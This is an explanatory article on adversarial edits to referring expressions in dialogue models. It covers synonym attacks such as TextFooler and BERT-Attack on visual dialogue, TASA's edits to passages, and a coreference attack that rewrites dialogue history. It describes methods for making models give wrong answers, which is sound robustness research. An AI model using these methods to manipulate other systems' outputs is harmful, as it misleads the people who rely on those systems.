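# Adversarial changes to pronouns, noun phrases and coreference in dialogue models

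## Referring expressions, dialogue history and adversarial changes

An adversarial change to a referring expression is a small, deliberate edit to the words that pick out a person, thing or event in a conversation. Researchers make these edits to test whether a dialogue model, a language model that answers turn by turn, still answers correctly when "the dog" becomes "it", when "it" becomes "the dog", or when a rewritten earlier turn changes what "it" refers to. The work draws on two older subjects, coreference (the study of which words in a text refer to the same thing) and adversarial machine learning (the search for inputs that make a model fail where a person would not). Most of the founding experiments tested models from 2018 to 2024, so their scores do not describe current models.

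Newer models still have trouble with references in long conversations. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese-language test, includes tasks in which a user asks "Does it still go that way?" and "it" refers to a rule from twenty or more turns back, although a similar rule came up more recently. GPT-5.5, the best of 22 model configurations, met every requirement in 41.1% of its responses. That figure covers six kinds of task, including resolving references, and Ye and colleagues chose the tasks partly because they were hard, so it does not show how often models misread a pronoun in ordinary use.

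### How a model receives a conversation

A dialogue model's memory of a chat is text that it receives again with each new turn. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, describes each text-generation request as independent and stateless, so the developer's program must either include the earlier turns with every new one or let OpenAI's service attach them. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of an open-source library, explains that software then turns the list of messages into a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), often with special markers that show where a user's or a model's message begins. The model generates its reply as a continuation of that sequence.

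The turns before the current one make up the dialogue history. Several of the founding experiments concern visual dialogue, in which a model answers a series of questions about an image. For that setting Yu and Rieser (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Visual Dialog*, write the history before question Qₜ as

H = (C, (Q₁, A₁), …, (Qₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁)),

where C is the image's caption and each pair is an earlier question with its answer. One of their examples of a question that needs H is "What color are they?" Nobody can answer it from the words alone, and the image may show several things that "they" could be. Anyone able to edit the history can therefore change what the question asks without touching the question.

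*Visual Dialog* (2016) describes VisDial, a dataset of conversations about images in which 38% of questions and 98% of dialogues contain at least one pronoun. In VQA, a dataset of stand-alone questions about images, only 9% of questions do. Some pronouns refer to nothing, like the "it" in "it is raining", but *VD-PCR* (2022), a paper on pronouns in VisDial, reports that about 73% are referential. Of the dialogues with a referential pronoun, 57% have at least two that refer to different things, so a model that always linked pronouns to the main object in the picture would often be wrong.

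Ordinary chats also depend on their history, though less than one might guess. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, had a language model classify user turns from real chat logs, and it labelled 36.4% as largely self-contained. The remaining turns, nearly two thirds, need something from earlier, often just the previous exchange. Huang and colleagues also tested four models, including GPT-5.2, and found that the quality of answers dropped substantially when they deleted the whole history.

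### Mentions, antecedents and coreference chains

In an invented conversation about a photograph of a brown dog and a white cat, the model opens with the caption "A dog and a cat are lying side by side." The user asks, "Are they awake?" and the model replies, "Only the dog is awake." In the fourth turn the user asks, "What color is it?" The right answer is "brown".

A *referring expression* is a word or phrase that picks out a person, thing or event, such as "a dog", "the dog" and "it" in the example. A *mention* is one occurrence of a referring expression in a text. The "it" in the fourth turn gets its reference from "the dog" in the third, so "the dog" is its *antecedent*. A *coreference link* is the relation between two mentions of the same thing, and linked mentions form a *coreference chain*. The example has one chain for the dog ("a dog", "the dog", "it") and one for the pair ("a dog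 and a cat", "they"), while "a cat" has no link to any other mention.

A *coreference resolver* is a program that recovers these chains. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, split the task into finding the mentions and grouping those that refer to the same thing. Phrases other than pronouns can also be hard to resolve. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a system that has just offered a 2pm flight on one airline and a 4pm flight on another must identify which flight a customer means by "the second one".

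Jurafsky and Martin also explain that speakers use a pronoun when the referent is already prominent and a longer phrase when the listener needs more help. English pronouns usually refer to something mentioned in the last sentence or two, whereas phrases like "the dog" can refer to something mentioned earlier. A pronoun gives little information by itself. "It" rules out plurals and normally people, but it fits the dog and the cat equally well. The surrounding conversation determines which one is meant, and an attacker can rewrite that conversation.

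### When a changed text counts as adversarial

Write F for the model, X for the original text, Y for the right answer and X_adv for the altered text. In the definition that Yu and Rieser use, the attacker starts from a text that the model handles correctly, F(X) = Y, and succeeds if F(X_adv) ≠ Y while three conditions hold:

1. Semantic similarity: Sim(X, X_adv) ≥ ε, where ε is a threshold that the attacker sets.
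2. Grammaticality: X_adv is fluent and grammatical.
3. Label consistency: people who read X_adv still give the answer Y.

Yu and Rieser computed Sim automatically, using the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector (a list of numbers). Sim is the cosine of the angle between the two sentences' vectors, and it is 1 when they point the same way. Their starting threshold was 0.5.

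Label consistency matters most here. If people would answer differently after the change, the model's "error" may be correct. Similarity is an imperfect stand-in for label consistency that a program can compute thousands of times during a search. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that a change preserved the meaning of a text. They proposed an average of 4 as the pass mark. The output of two synonym attacks, run against the LSTM and BERT classifiers of that period, averaged 2.70 and 3.28. When they tightened the checks on one of the attacks to match human judgment, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

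*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the term "second-order adversarial example" for a text that fools the similarity checker, regardless of its effect on the model under attack. If the checker wrongly passes a text whose meaning has changed, there is no reason to expect the model to give the same answer as before.

A perturbation (a deliberate, usually small change to the input) can also change the correct answer while keeping the meaning. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" changes the correct label but not the meaning. For dialogue, it is simplest to call a perturbation *meaning-preserving* if a competent reader would still answer the question in the same way.

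Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may be able to send inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between. TextFooler and BERT-Attack, two programs that replace single words with near-synonyms, need only black-box access. Many tests of reference need even less access, since the experimenter can write the altered conversations once and give the same ones to every model. A search for edits that fool one particular model approaches that model's worst case, while a fixed set of edits measures average performance over the edits the experimenter chose.

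### Five operations on one conversation

The table uses the short conversation about the dog to show what the main kinds of edit do. Each row changes only one of the conversation's four turns.

| Operation | Altered turn | Right answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Noun to synonym | Turn 3: "Only the hound is awake." | Brown |
| Pronoun to noun phrase | Turn 4: "What color is the dog?" | Brown |
| Noun phrase to pronoun | Turn 3: "Only it is awake." | Unclear |
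| Change to a surrounding turn that cuts a link | Turn 3: "Only the cat is asleep." | White |
| Swap to a different referent | Turn 3: "Only the cat is awake." | White |

Replacing "dog" with "hound" should not change the answer, because "hound" fits only one animal in the photograph. "Pet" is also close in meaning to "dog", but it fits both animals, so the user's "it" has no clear referent after "Only the pet is awake". A word-level attack picks replacements that are close in meaning and change the model's output, but it does not check what the word refers to.

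Conversely, a phrase can be a safe replacement without being a synonym. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, uses a sentence in which Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, "so he had less time to get ready for school." Replacing "Robert" with "my friend" should not change who "he" is. Porada argues that language models can be too sensitive to rewordings like this. The support is somewhat indirect because the experiments, first published in 2021 with RoBERTa-generation models, measured how the models rated the plausibility of events. For instance, a model could rate a person breathing as highly plausible but not a dentist breathing.

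Replacing the pronoun in the last turn with "the dog" makes the referent explicit. The answer stays the same, and the question should, if anything, get easier, since a reader no longer needs the history. However, a replacement phrase can also add unwanted information, as in "What color is the brown dog?", which keeps the referent but reveals the answer.

Whether a pronoun can safely replace a noun phrase depends on where the phrase appears in the dialogue. If the user had asked "What color is the dog?", changing it to "What color is it?" would do no harm, because the previous turn mentioned the dog. In the third turn, however, only the phrase "the dog" shows which of the two animals the user means. If "it" replaces that phrase, the reader has to guess, and the best reply is to ask which animal the user means. A test that counts this reply as a failure is flawed.

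Changing "dog" to "cat" is a different kind of test. "Only the cat is awake" is false of the photograph, and it makes the next question about the cat, so the right answer becomes "white". Because people no longer give the answer Y, the edit does not meet the definition of an adversarial example. It is still useful, because a model that ignored the history entirely would pass every test that edits the history without changing its meaning. Swaps catch such a model because its answer stays the same when it should change.

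### Sentence meaning and conversation meaning

The remaining change is from "Only the dog is awake" to "Only the cat is asleep". If there is one dog and one cat, each either awake or asleep, both sentences are true exactly when the dog is awake and the cat is asleep. Somebody checking the new sentence against the photograph would therefore accept it. The user's question is unchanged, but the antecedent of "it" is now "the cat", so the right answer changes from "brown" to "white".

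*Changing the Context*, by Groenendijk and Stokhof, credits a well-known pair of examples in semantics to the linguist Barbara Partee. If a speaker says "I dropped ten marbles and found all of them, except for one", they can naturally continue with "It is probably under the sofa." The same continuation sounds odd after "I dropped ten marbles and found only nine of them." Both openings convey the same facts, and a listener can infer from either that a marble is missing, but only the first contains a phrase, "except for one", that "it" can refer back to.

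Groenendijk and Stokhof conclude that a sentence gives its hearer information both about the world and about which things the conversation has introduced that a later pronoun can pick up. On their account, the meaning of a sentence is the way it changes the context for what comes next. They add that the odd version becomes acceptable if the speaker pauses before the second sentence, so these judgments are not all-or-nothing.

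A coreference link can also break without a new one replacing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anaphora* entry contains the sequence "Bryan didn't buy a bottle of wine. It is a pinot noir." The first sentence contains "a bottle of wine", but because of the negation, there is no particular bottle for "it" to refer to.

The similarity condition misses all of this because its score ignores the following turn. In the definition that Yu and Rieser use, X is a sentence from the question or the history, and Sim compares it with its replacement. Let A(H, Q) be the answer that a competent reader gives to question Q after history H. An edit that turns H into H_adv preserves meaning when A(H_adv, Q) = A(H, Q), and high similarity between the old sentence and its replacement does not guarantee that. In the second-order examples the checker misjudges the sentences, but here an edit can change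 the conversation even when the checker judges them correctly.

A filter that scores sentences one at a time could also reject harmless edits. Out of context, "What color is it?" and "What color is the dog?" have different meanings, so a strict enough threshold would reject the edit from one to the other. After "Only the dog is awake", they mean the same thing. The filter could therefore reject this edit and accept the one that changes the dog to a cat.

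## Synonym attacks on single words in visual dialogue

Yu and Rieser used a similarity filter of this kind when they attacked visual dialogue models, in work released in July 2022 and published in the Findings of the ACL in 2023. They ran the synonym programs TextFooler and BERT-Attack against ten models published between 2019 and 2021. The results are a baseline for word-level attacks, and the attack's design explains why pronouns needed a different method.

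### The task and its scores

*Visual Dialog* built the VisDial dataset by pairing crowd workers in a live chat. One worker saw an image and its caption, while the other saw only the caption and asked ten questions to imagine the scene better. The questioner had to learn new details from the answers, so the questions depend on earlier turns. In one chat about an elephant, the answer mentions "a blue fence in background, like an enclosure", and the next question is "Is the enclosure inside or outside?" According to *Modeling Coreference Relations in Visual Dialog* (2022), version 1.0 of the dataset has about 123,000 dialogues for training, 2,000 for validation and 8,000 for testing.

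A model receives the image, the caption, the dialogue history, a question and 100 candidate answers, and must rank the candidates. These are the answer that the human gave, answers to similar questions, popular answers and random ones. The task uses ranking because automatic scores for free-form answers agree poorly with human judgment, as Das, Parikh and Batra (2019) explain in *Response to “Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue”*.

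R@1 (recall at 1) is the percentage of questions for which the model ranks the human's answer first. R@5 and R@10 are the percentages for which it ranks that answer in the top five and top ten. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank, so an answer ranked second scores 0.5 and one ranked tenth scores 0.1. The reports usually multiply MRR by 100.

These scores accept only one answer, although the list may contain both "yes" and "yeah". Das and colleagues therefore had four people mark every candidate as correct or not. The relevance of a candidate is the share of people who accepted it, and K is the number of candidates that at least one person accepted. NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain) adds up relevance over the top K places, with less credit further down, and divides by the best total that any ordering could reach:

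NDCG = 100 × [Σᵢ₌₁ᴷ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1)] ÷ [the same sum for the best ordering].

Suppose the human answered "yes" and all four judges accepted only "yes" and "yeah". A model that ranks "yeah" first and "yes" second scores 0 on R@1, 0.5 on reciprocal rank and 100 on NDCG. A model that ranks "no" first and "yes" second has the same R@1 and reciprocal rank, but its NDCG is only about 39.

NDCG is biased toward vague answers such as "I don't know" because they are acceptable replies to so many questions (Schwartz, 2021). This bias probably affected one of Yu and Rieser's results. Before any attack, the P1+P2 model had the second-highest NDCG of the ten models, 73.4, but the lowest R@1, 41.9.

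### How the attack chooses a word and its replacement

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, and *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduced the program of that name. Both groups attacked classifiers, including versions of BERT, a language model from 2018. Yu and Rieser adapted these attacks to a visual dialogue question as follows.

1. Delete each word w in turn and record how much the model's score for the right answer drops: I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w). A large drop marks w as a vulnerable word.
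2. Sort the words by I(w) and discard any on a stop list, a list of very common words such as "the", "is" and "it".
3. For the most vulnerable word that remains, fetch a set of candidate replacements.
4. Throw out candidates that are a different part of speech, and those that leave the new sentence too dissimilar from the old one.
5. Try the rest. If one of them changes the model's top answer, stop. If none does, keep the best replacement so far and move on to the next word.

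The two programs differ mainly in where they get candidate replacements. TextFooler looks them up in a fixed set of word vectors built for finding synonyms. Jin and colleagues took up to 50 neighbors with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Each word has the same vector in every sentence, so the program cannot distinguish between a word's senses. In Yu and Rieser's examples, it changed "Is it a flat screen?" to "Is it a loft screen?" and replaced "faces" with "confront" in a question about a close-up.

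BERT-Attack gets its candidates from a masked language model, which predicts the words that could fill a position from the words around it. Normally that position is blanked out. Li and colleagues left the original word in, because if "cat" is blanked out of "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well. Leaving the word in makes the candidates fit the sentence better, but words that fit the same position can have opposite meanings. When Yu and Rieser checked candidates only for part of speech, BERT-Attack changed "Are they indoors?" to "Are they outdoors?"

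The similarity check is supposed to catch such cases. Yu and Rieser varied its threshold in BERT-Attack runs against one model, MCA-I-H, on the 2,064 validation dialogues:

| Minimum similarity | Successful attacks | Relative fall in R@1 | A change that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 135 | 6.0% | "a large church" to "a big church" |
| 0.5 | 198 | 9.6% | "her hair" to "her wig" |
| 0.3 | 215 | 10.8% | "buildings" to "houses" |
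| 0.1 | 219 | 10.8% | "titled" to "untitled" |

At the 0.5 setting used in the main experiments, the filter accepts "Is her wig pulled back?" as a version of "Is her hair pulled back?", although the new question assumes that the woman is wearing a wig, which may be false.

### Attacks on the question

All ten models take the question as input, but they differ in whether they also take the image, the history or both. The five MCA models share one design, so they give the cleanest comparison. The other five come from three lines of work. The table gives R@1 before and after each attack.

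| Model | Other inputs | Before | After BERT-Attack | After TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCA-I | Image | 46.6 | 38.2 | 36.1 |
| MCA-H | History | 45.9 | 40.0 | 39.1 |
| MCA-I-H | Both | 50.0 | 45.2 | 43.1 |
| MCA-I-HGQ | Both | 50.8 | 45.6 | 44.2 |
| MCA-I-VGH | Both | 48.6 | 43.3 | 41.5 |
| RvA | Both | 49.9 | 43.9 | 43.6 |
| P1 | Image | 48.8 | 43.5 | 42.6 |
| P1+P2 | Both | 41.9 | 37.1 | 35.8 |
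| SLG | Both | 49.1 | 43.9 | 43.1 |
| SLG+KT | Both | 48.7 | 42.6 | 41.6 |

TextFooler did somewhat more damage, but BERT-Attack needed only about five queries per question, compared with about twenty for TextFooler. Both changed roughly 17% of the words, or one word in a question of average length (6.2 words).

Yu and Rieser conclude that reading the history makes a model more robust, but their results support this better within the MCA family than across the other models. Under BERT-Attack, the image-only MCA model lost 18.0% of its R@1, while the versions that read both the image and the history lost between 9.6% and 10.9%. P1 reads no history, yet it lost 10.9%, which is less than the history-reading models RvA (12.0%), P1+P2 (11.5%) and SLG+KT (12.5%). So history seems to help in the MCA models, and something else about P1 gave it similar protection.

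Some of the drop in R@1 does not reflect worse answers. When BERT-Attack changed "pets" to "animals" in "Are there any pets in the photo?", MCA-I-H's top answer changed from "No pets or people" to "No", which is just as good. NDCG gives credit for the new answer, and it fell by 8.4% for this model, compared with 9.6% for R@1. Other changes in the model's answers were clear failures. It switched from "No" to "Yes" when asked whether a mannequin was a "girl" instead of a "woman", and from "White" to "Not sure" when "color" became "colour" in "What color is the plane?"

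These losses are small compared with those the same programs caused in review classification. Jin and colleagues cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on movie reviews from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing about 6% of the words, and Li and colleagues cut it to 11.4% with even fewer changes. A review averages 215 words, so the attacker has far more words to choose from. The choice of word also matters more in reviews. On a set of shorter reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy to 11.5%, but only to 68.3% when it chose words at random. For Yu and Rieser's questions, changing a random word reduced MCA-I-H's R@1 by 7.6%, not much less than the 9.6% from changing the most vulnerable one. After the stop list is applied, a question may have only one or two words left to choose from.

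Length cannot fully explain the difference, though. TextFooler also cut BERT's accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0% on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where the sentences it altered averaged eight words. Some of that drop is an artifact. In an example from Jin and colleagues' error analysis, the premise is about a "kid" running and the attack changes "kid" to "girl" in the conclusion. The conclusion no longer follows, so a model that changes its answer is right to do so. Dropping both the part-of-speech and similarity checks only raised MCA-I-H's loss to 11.6%, so a strict filter doesn't explain the difference either, and the experiments don't establish what does.

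### Attacks on the history

Yu and Rieser then applied the procedure to the caption and the earlier turns, and it hardly ever changed the top answer. They switched to a weaker criterion, counting an attack as a success if it lowered the probability of the right answer, and reported perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model's prediction is. Perplexity rose from 53.2 to 60.0 for MCA-H, which takes no image as input, from 49.5 to 51.9 for MCA-I-H, and from 53.4 to 56.4 for RvA. It did not change for P1+P2 or for MCA-I-VGH, which uses only one round of the history.

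The results suggest that most of these models take some account of the history. Yu and Rieser think the results confirm that history makes models more robust, but a model can be sensitive to edits in an input without that input making it more robust. The method itself also produces some of the rise in uncertainty, because it searches for edits that lower the right answer's probability. Without a comparison with random edits to the history, we can't tell how much of the rise is due to the choice of words.

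An unchanged answer may also mean only that the model ignored the edited turn. Earlier work cited by Yu and Rieser had found that history added little to overall VisDial scores and mattered mainly for some questions. Researchers later put questions of this kind in a separate subset called VisDialConv. An average over all questions therefore mostly reflects attacks on history that makes no difference to the answer.

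The attack on MCA-I-H picked a word in the caption 44.9% of the time, more often than in the earlier questions or the earlier answers. Yu and Rieser consider the caption the most informative part of the history. This is plausible because the caption introduces the main things in the picture and will contain many first mentions. But a caption also has more nouns to replace than an answer, since answers in VisDial average only 2.9 words and many are just "yes" or "no".

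### What people made of the altered questions

Three crowd workers rated each of the 198 successful attacks on MCA-I-H's questions. Similarity of meaning averaged 3.56 on a scale from 1 to 4 without the image and 3.52 with it, and grammar averaged 4.43 out of 5. By majority vote, the answer stayed the same for 86.4% of the altered questions and changed for 8.1%, and raters were unsure about the remaining 5.5%. So roughly one in seven of the attacks counted as successful did not clearly meet the condition of label consistency.

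That is a better result than word-level attacks get on some other tasks. Li and colleagues asked people to label original and altered sentence pairs from MNLI, another test of whether one sentence follows from another. Human accuracy was 90% on the originals and 70% on the altered pairs, so a good part of the model's drop must come from changes in meaning.

The high ratings for VisDial make more sense given what the attack actually changed:

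| Type of change | Share of attacks | Grammar score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| British versus American English | 34.9% | 4.92 |
| Synonyms and near-synonyms | 34.3% | 4.42 |
| Singular versus plural | 19.7% | 3.97 |
| Comparatives and superlatives | 4.0% | 4.21 |
| Other, mostly grammatical changes | 7.1% | 3.45 |

The largest group is mostly spelling variants, like "color" and "colour", with a few pairs such as "bathroom" and "restroom". Surprisingly, a spelling variant could change these models' answers, but this has no bearing on reference, because "the plane" refers to the same plane in "What color is the plane?" and "What colour is the plane?"

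The effect of changing a noun between singular and plural can depend on the scene. According to the raters' instructions, for example, the difference in meaning between "dog" and "dogs" in a question about whether the animal is a Cocker Spaniel depends on whether there is more than one dog. The same can be true of near-synonyms. "Is the furnace lit?" scored 2.33 as a replacement for "Is the fireplace lit?" when raters saw only the text and 1.67 when they also saw the living room in the picture.

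The ratings cover only attacks on the question, so nobody checked whether the edits to the history preserved the meaning of the conversation. Yu and Rieser's sample screen for judging answers also shows only an image, a question and an answer, with no earlier turns. A rater who saw the question "What color is it?" on that screen would have to guess what "it" referred to.

### Why the attack leaves pronouns alone

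In the question "What color is it?" from the conversation about the dog and the cat, the attack can change only "color", probably to "colour" at most. The other three words are on Yu and Rieser's stop list, including "it", the word that decides the answer.

Jin and colleagues excluded stop words from TextFooler's targets to protect the grammar of the text. Yu and Rieser extended the stop-word list for visual dialogue and used it in all their main experiments because, they reported, replacing question words, prepositions or pronouns produced highly ungrammatical sentences. When they ran the attack without the list, MCA-I-H's R@1 fell by 12.6% rather than 9.6%, and its NDCG by 9.2% rather than 8.4%, but its MRR fell by less, 10.3% rather than 14.4%. Including the common words evidently gives the attacker some extra opportunities, but the test didn't separate pronouns from the other words, so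 the pronouns' contribution is unknown.

The bad grammar comes from how these programs choose replacements. They swap one word for another of the same part of speech, but pronouns have no synonyms in the ordinary sense, so only another pronoun passes the check for "it". "What color is them?" is ungrammatical, and "What color is she?" is grammatical but refers to something else or to nothing. "The dog" would keep the reference, but it is two words long. If the dog were called Rex, "Rex" would be short enough, but the check would reject it because it is a name, and it would not appear as a synonym of "it" in any set of word vectors.

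The method can't replace pronouns, but it can make them harder to interpret, because it can replace nouns in the history, including the antecedents of later pronouns. Both programs also work through a text one position at a time, so a word-level attack on a long history can accidentally break a coreference chain. If "the dog" appears in three turns, for example, the attack can change only one of them to "the hound", and a reader might then wonder whether there are two animals.

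### Pronouns as an obstacle to word substitution

Attacks on other kinds of text have run into the same difficulty. In *TASA*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2022) attacked extractive question answering, in which a model reads a passage and marks the stretch of text that answers a question. Their attack built on a weakness they had found in the target models, which dated from about 2016 to 2020 and included BERT. When they deleted the names that the answer sentence shared with the question, BERT's exact-match score, the percentage of answers it got word for word, fell by only 5.4 points. Deleting the other shared content words, such as nouns and verbs, lowered it by 18.6 points, so BERT was apparently relying more on matching words than on tracking who did what.

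TASA exploits this with two edits. First, it substitutes synonyms for the content words that the answer sentence shares with the question, which makes the sentence look less relevant. Then it adds a copy of the original sentence to the end of the passage, keeping the shared words but changing the names and giving a false answer. If the original says that Tesla investigated something, the copy might say that Charlie did.

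Pronouns make this difficult, so TASA replaces them with the names they stand for before it starts editing. Cao and colleagues give the example of a sentence that begins "His patented AC induction motor", where "His" means "Nikola Tesla's". A program has no good way to choose a substitute for "His" from that sentence alone. If "His" stayed in the added sentence, a reader who took it to mean Tesla's again would see a false statement about Tesla that contradicts the original, when the attack needs a harmless statement about someone else.

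The complete TASA attack cut BERT's exact-match score on SQuAD, a standard set of questions about passages, from 80.9 to 40.1. Without the pronoun step, the score was 39.95 and the method produced 9,374 usable passages instead of 9,559. Replacing pronouns therefore prepares the text for the attack but adds nothing measurable to its strength. One likely reason is that many of the answer sentences already contain a name, so there is nothing to replace. The synonyms and the added sentence caused the drop, since the score was 59.6 without the synonyms and 54.1 without the added sentence. People judged that the right answer had survived in 79.1% of TASA's passages, about the same as for TextFooler (79.9%).

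Cao and colleagues removed coreference links so that they could edit words safely. In *The Dialog Must Go On*, Kang and colleagues (2023) used the links in an attack that picks words in the dialogue history because they refer to something in the current question. Yu, Cheng and Chu (2024) chose the same text attack in *Evaluation of the Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based Visual Dialog System* to test BLIP-2, a model that joins an image encoder to a large language model.

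## The coreference attack on visual dialogue

Kang and colleagues introduced the coreference attack in a paper mainly about generative self-training, a way to get more training data for visual dialogue than people can write. A "teacher" model learns from the human conversations in VisDial, and a second model learns to ask the questions. The two then produce artificial conversations about unlabeled pictures from the web, and a "student" model trains on these together with the human ones. This increased the training data from 1.2 million question-answer pairs to 12.9 million. The student can then serve as the next teacher, and Kang and colleagues ran up to three rounds. They attacked the models to find out whether the students were harder to fool than the original teacher.

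### How the attack edits a conversation

For each question, the attack prepares an altered history in four steps:

1. Run a coreference resolver on the conversation. Kang and colleagues used NeuralCoref, an open-source neural network. Hugging Face's *Neuralcoref*, the post that announced it, describes the task as guessing which mention a pronoun like "she" refers to.
2. Find the words in the history that refer to the objects in the current question.
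3. Look up each of these words in a set of counter-fitted word vectors, which TextFooler also uses to find synonyms.
4. Replace the word with its nearest neighbor, meaning the word at the smallest cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity).

The model then receives the altered history with the original image, question and candidate answers.

An example from *Recursive Visual Attention in Visual Dialog* (2019) can illustrate the attack. The dialogue history contains the question "How many lamps are there?", and a later question is whether "they" are on or off. The resolver should link "they" to "lamps". If the nearest neighbor of "lamps" were "lights", the attack would change the earlier question to "How many lights are there?" and leave the later one unchanged. Most readers would still give the same answer, unless the room also had ceiling lights.

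NeuralCoref uses only the text, so it can pick the wrong antecedent when only the picture makes the reference clear. The attack would then edit a word that the question doesn't depend on. These mistakes probably weaken the attack, but they shouldn't make it much more likely to change the right answer.

Kang and colleagues always took the nearest neighbor because they had noticed that other synonyms damaged the meaning of the history. As they describe it, the procedure doesn't use the model under attack, so the teacher and students all get the same altered conversations.

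### Counter-fitted word vectors

Ordinary word vectors come from the contexts in which words appear, so words with similar contexts get similar vectors, and opposites often have nearly identical contexts. In GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, the nearest neighbors of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive", and the nearest neighbor of "east" is "west". An attack that relied on these vectors would often reverse the meaning of the text.

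Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, set out to fix this for dialogue systems. A restaurant-booking system, for example, should treat "pricey" as another word for "expensive" but not "cheaper". Their method starts from existing vectors v, a list S of synonym pairs and a list A of antonym pairs. It then looks for new vectors v′ that make the sum of three costs as small as possible. With d for cosine distance, the costs are:

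- Antonyms: Σ₍ᵤ,w₎∈A max(0, 1 − d(v′ᵤ, v′w))
- Synonyms: Σ₍ᵤ,w₎∈S d(v′ᵤ, v′w)
- Neighborhoods: Σᵢ Σⱼ∈N(i) max(0, d(v′ᵢ, v′ⱼ) − d(vᵢ, vⱼ))

The antonym loss is zero when the two vectors are at right angles or further apart, and the synonym loss is zero only when they point the same way. In the third loss, N(i) is the set of words that started within a distance of 0.2 of word i. This loss grows if those words move away from word i, so when a word moves, its old neighbors tend to move with it. Mrkšić and colleagues weighted the three losses equally and used 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs. The pairs came from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations, and a large database of paraphrases.

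After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbors of "expensive" in GloVe were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". Counter-fitting also raised the vectors' rank correlation with human ratings of similarity, from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe and from 0.69 to 0.74 for the best vectors available then.

A nearest neighbor can still be a poor replacement. After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbors of "British" were "Brits", "London", "BBC", "UK" and "Britain", hardly any of which could replace it in a sentence. Mrkšić and colleagues also listed word pairs that were much too similar in the original vectors. Counter-fitting corrected "sunset" and "sunrise" but not "groom" and "bride", or "girl" and "maid". If "bride" were the closest word to "groom", which the paper does not show, the attack would make text about one person in a wedding photograph refer to the other person.

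*Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017), which introduced a successor method, identifies one likely cause. Counter-fitting pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart without accounting for how each move affects a word's relation to other words. A word can therefore end up closer to an unrelated word than to its synonym, and an attack that takes only the nearest neighbor would pick the unrelated word.

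### What a synonym of a pronoun could be

According to Kang and colleagues, the attack replaces noun phrases or pronouns with synonyms. Pronouns have no ordinary synonyms, so the best substitute for "it" would be another expression from the same coreference chain, such as "the dog".

The resolver finds such expressions, but the attack uses the chains only to decide which words to change. It takes the new words from the word vectors, so the nearest neighbor of "it" is the same whether the pronoun refers to a dog or an airport. That neighbor is most likely another pronoun or some other very common word.

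Longer noun phrases pose a similar problem. Each vector represents a single word, so the attack cannot replace "the brown dog" as a unit. It can only change "dog" or "brown", and the new word may not fit the rest of the phrase.

Kang and colleagues' scores don't separate pronouns from nouns, so it is unclear how many pronouns the attack changed in practice. Yu and colleagues, who used the same attack a year later, describe it as replacing noun phrases and don't mention pronouns, and the word that changes in their example is a noun. Most of the effect therefore probably comes from nouns. If so, the attack tests whether a model can still connect a pronoun in the question to an antecedent that now has a different name. This does test coreference, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the pronoun itself changes.

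### Questions that need the history

Yu and Rieser tested their attack on the history with all kinds of VisDial questions, including many that don't depend on the history. Kang and colleagues ran the coreference attack only on VisDialConv, the subset of questions that do depend on it, such as "can you tell what it is for?"

Agarwal, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *History for Visual Dialog*, built VisDialConv by showing crowd workers an image and a question without the dialogue history. Three workers judged each of 1,035 questions, and Agarwal and colleagues kept the 885 on which at least two agreed. For 67% of these, the workers said they could confidently answer from the image. For only 97 questions (11%), they wanted to know what came earlier in the dialogue, and these became VisDialConv. Most of the remaining questions called for common sense or a guess.

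*Modality-Balanced Models for Visual Dialogue* (2020) describes a similar exercise in which two annotators also saw the right answer. They judged that the image alone was enough to answer about 80% of 1,000 questions.

These figures are surprising given how many VisDial questions contain a pronoun. Agarwal and colleagues attribute much of this to questions like "Is it sunny?", where "it" refers to nothing. The image can also show what a pronoun refers to. If the photograph contains only one animal, nobody needs the dialogue history to answer "What color is it?"

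Models do fairly well on VisDialConv even without the dialogue history. The image-only model MCA-I had an NDCG of 52.1, and the four versions that also use the history scored between 53.0 and 55.5. After further training on people's relevance ratings, MCA-I reached 58.7 and the others 59.9 to 62.9. Adding the history therefore raised NDCG by only roughly one to four points, even though the questions were chosen because people need the history to answer them.

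The gap is small partly because NDCG is biased toward vague answers. Agarwal and colleagues found that at least 13% of the answers MCA-I-H ranked first were noncommittal, such as "I cannot tell".

### Scores before and after the attack

Kang and colleagues tested models built on ViLBERT, an image-and-text model from 2019. The table shows the models' NDCG on VisDialConv. The "all images" student trained on conversations about every picture in a large web collection, while the other students used only pictures that resembled those in VisDial.

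| Model | No attack | Coreference attack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 56.55 | 52.60 | 3.95 |
| Student, one round, all images | 58.53 | 54.26 | 4.27 |
| Student, one round | 58.63 | 54.34 | 4.29 |
| Student, two rounds | 56.92 | 52.69 | 4.23 |
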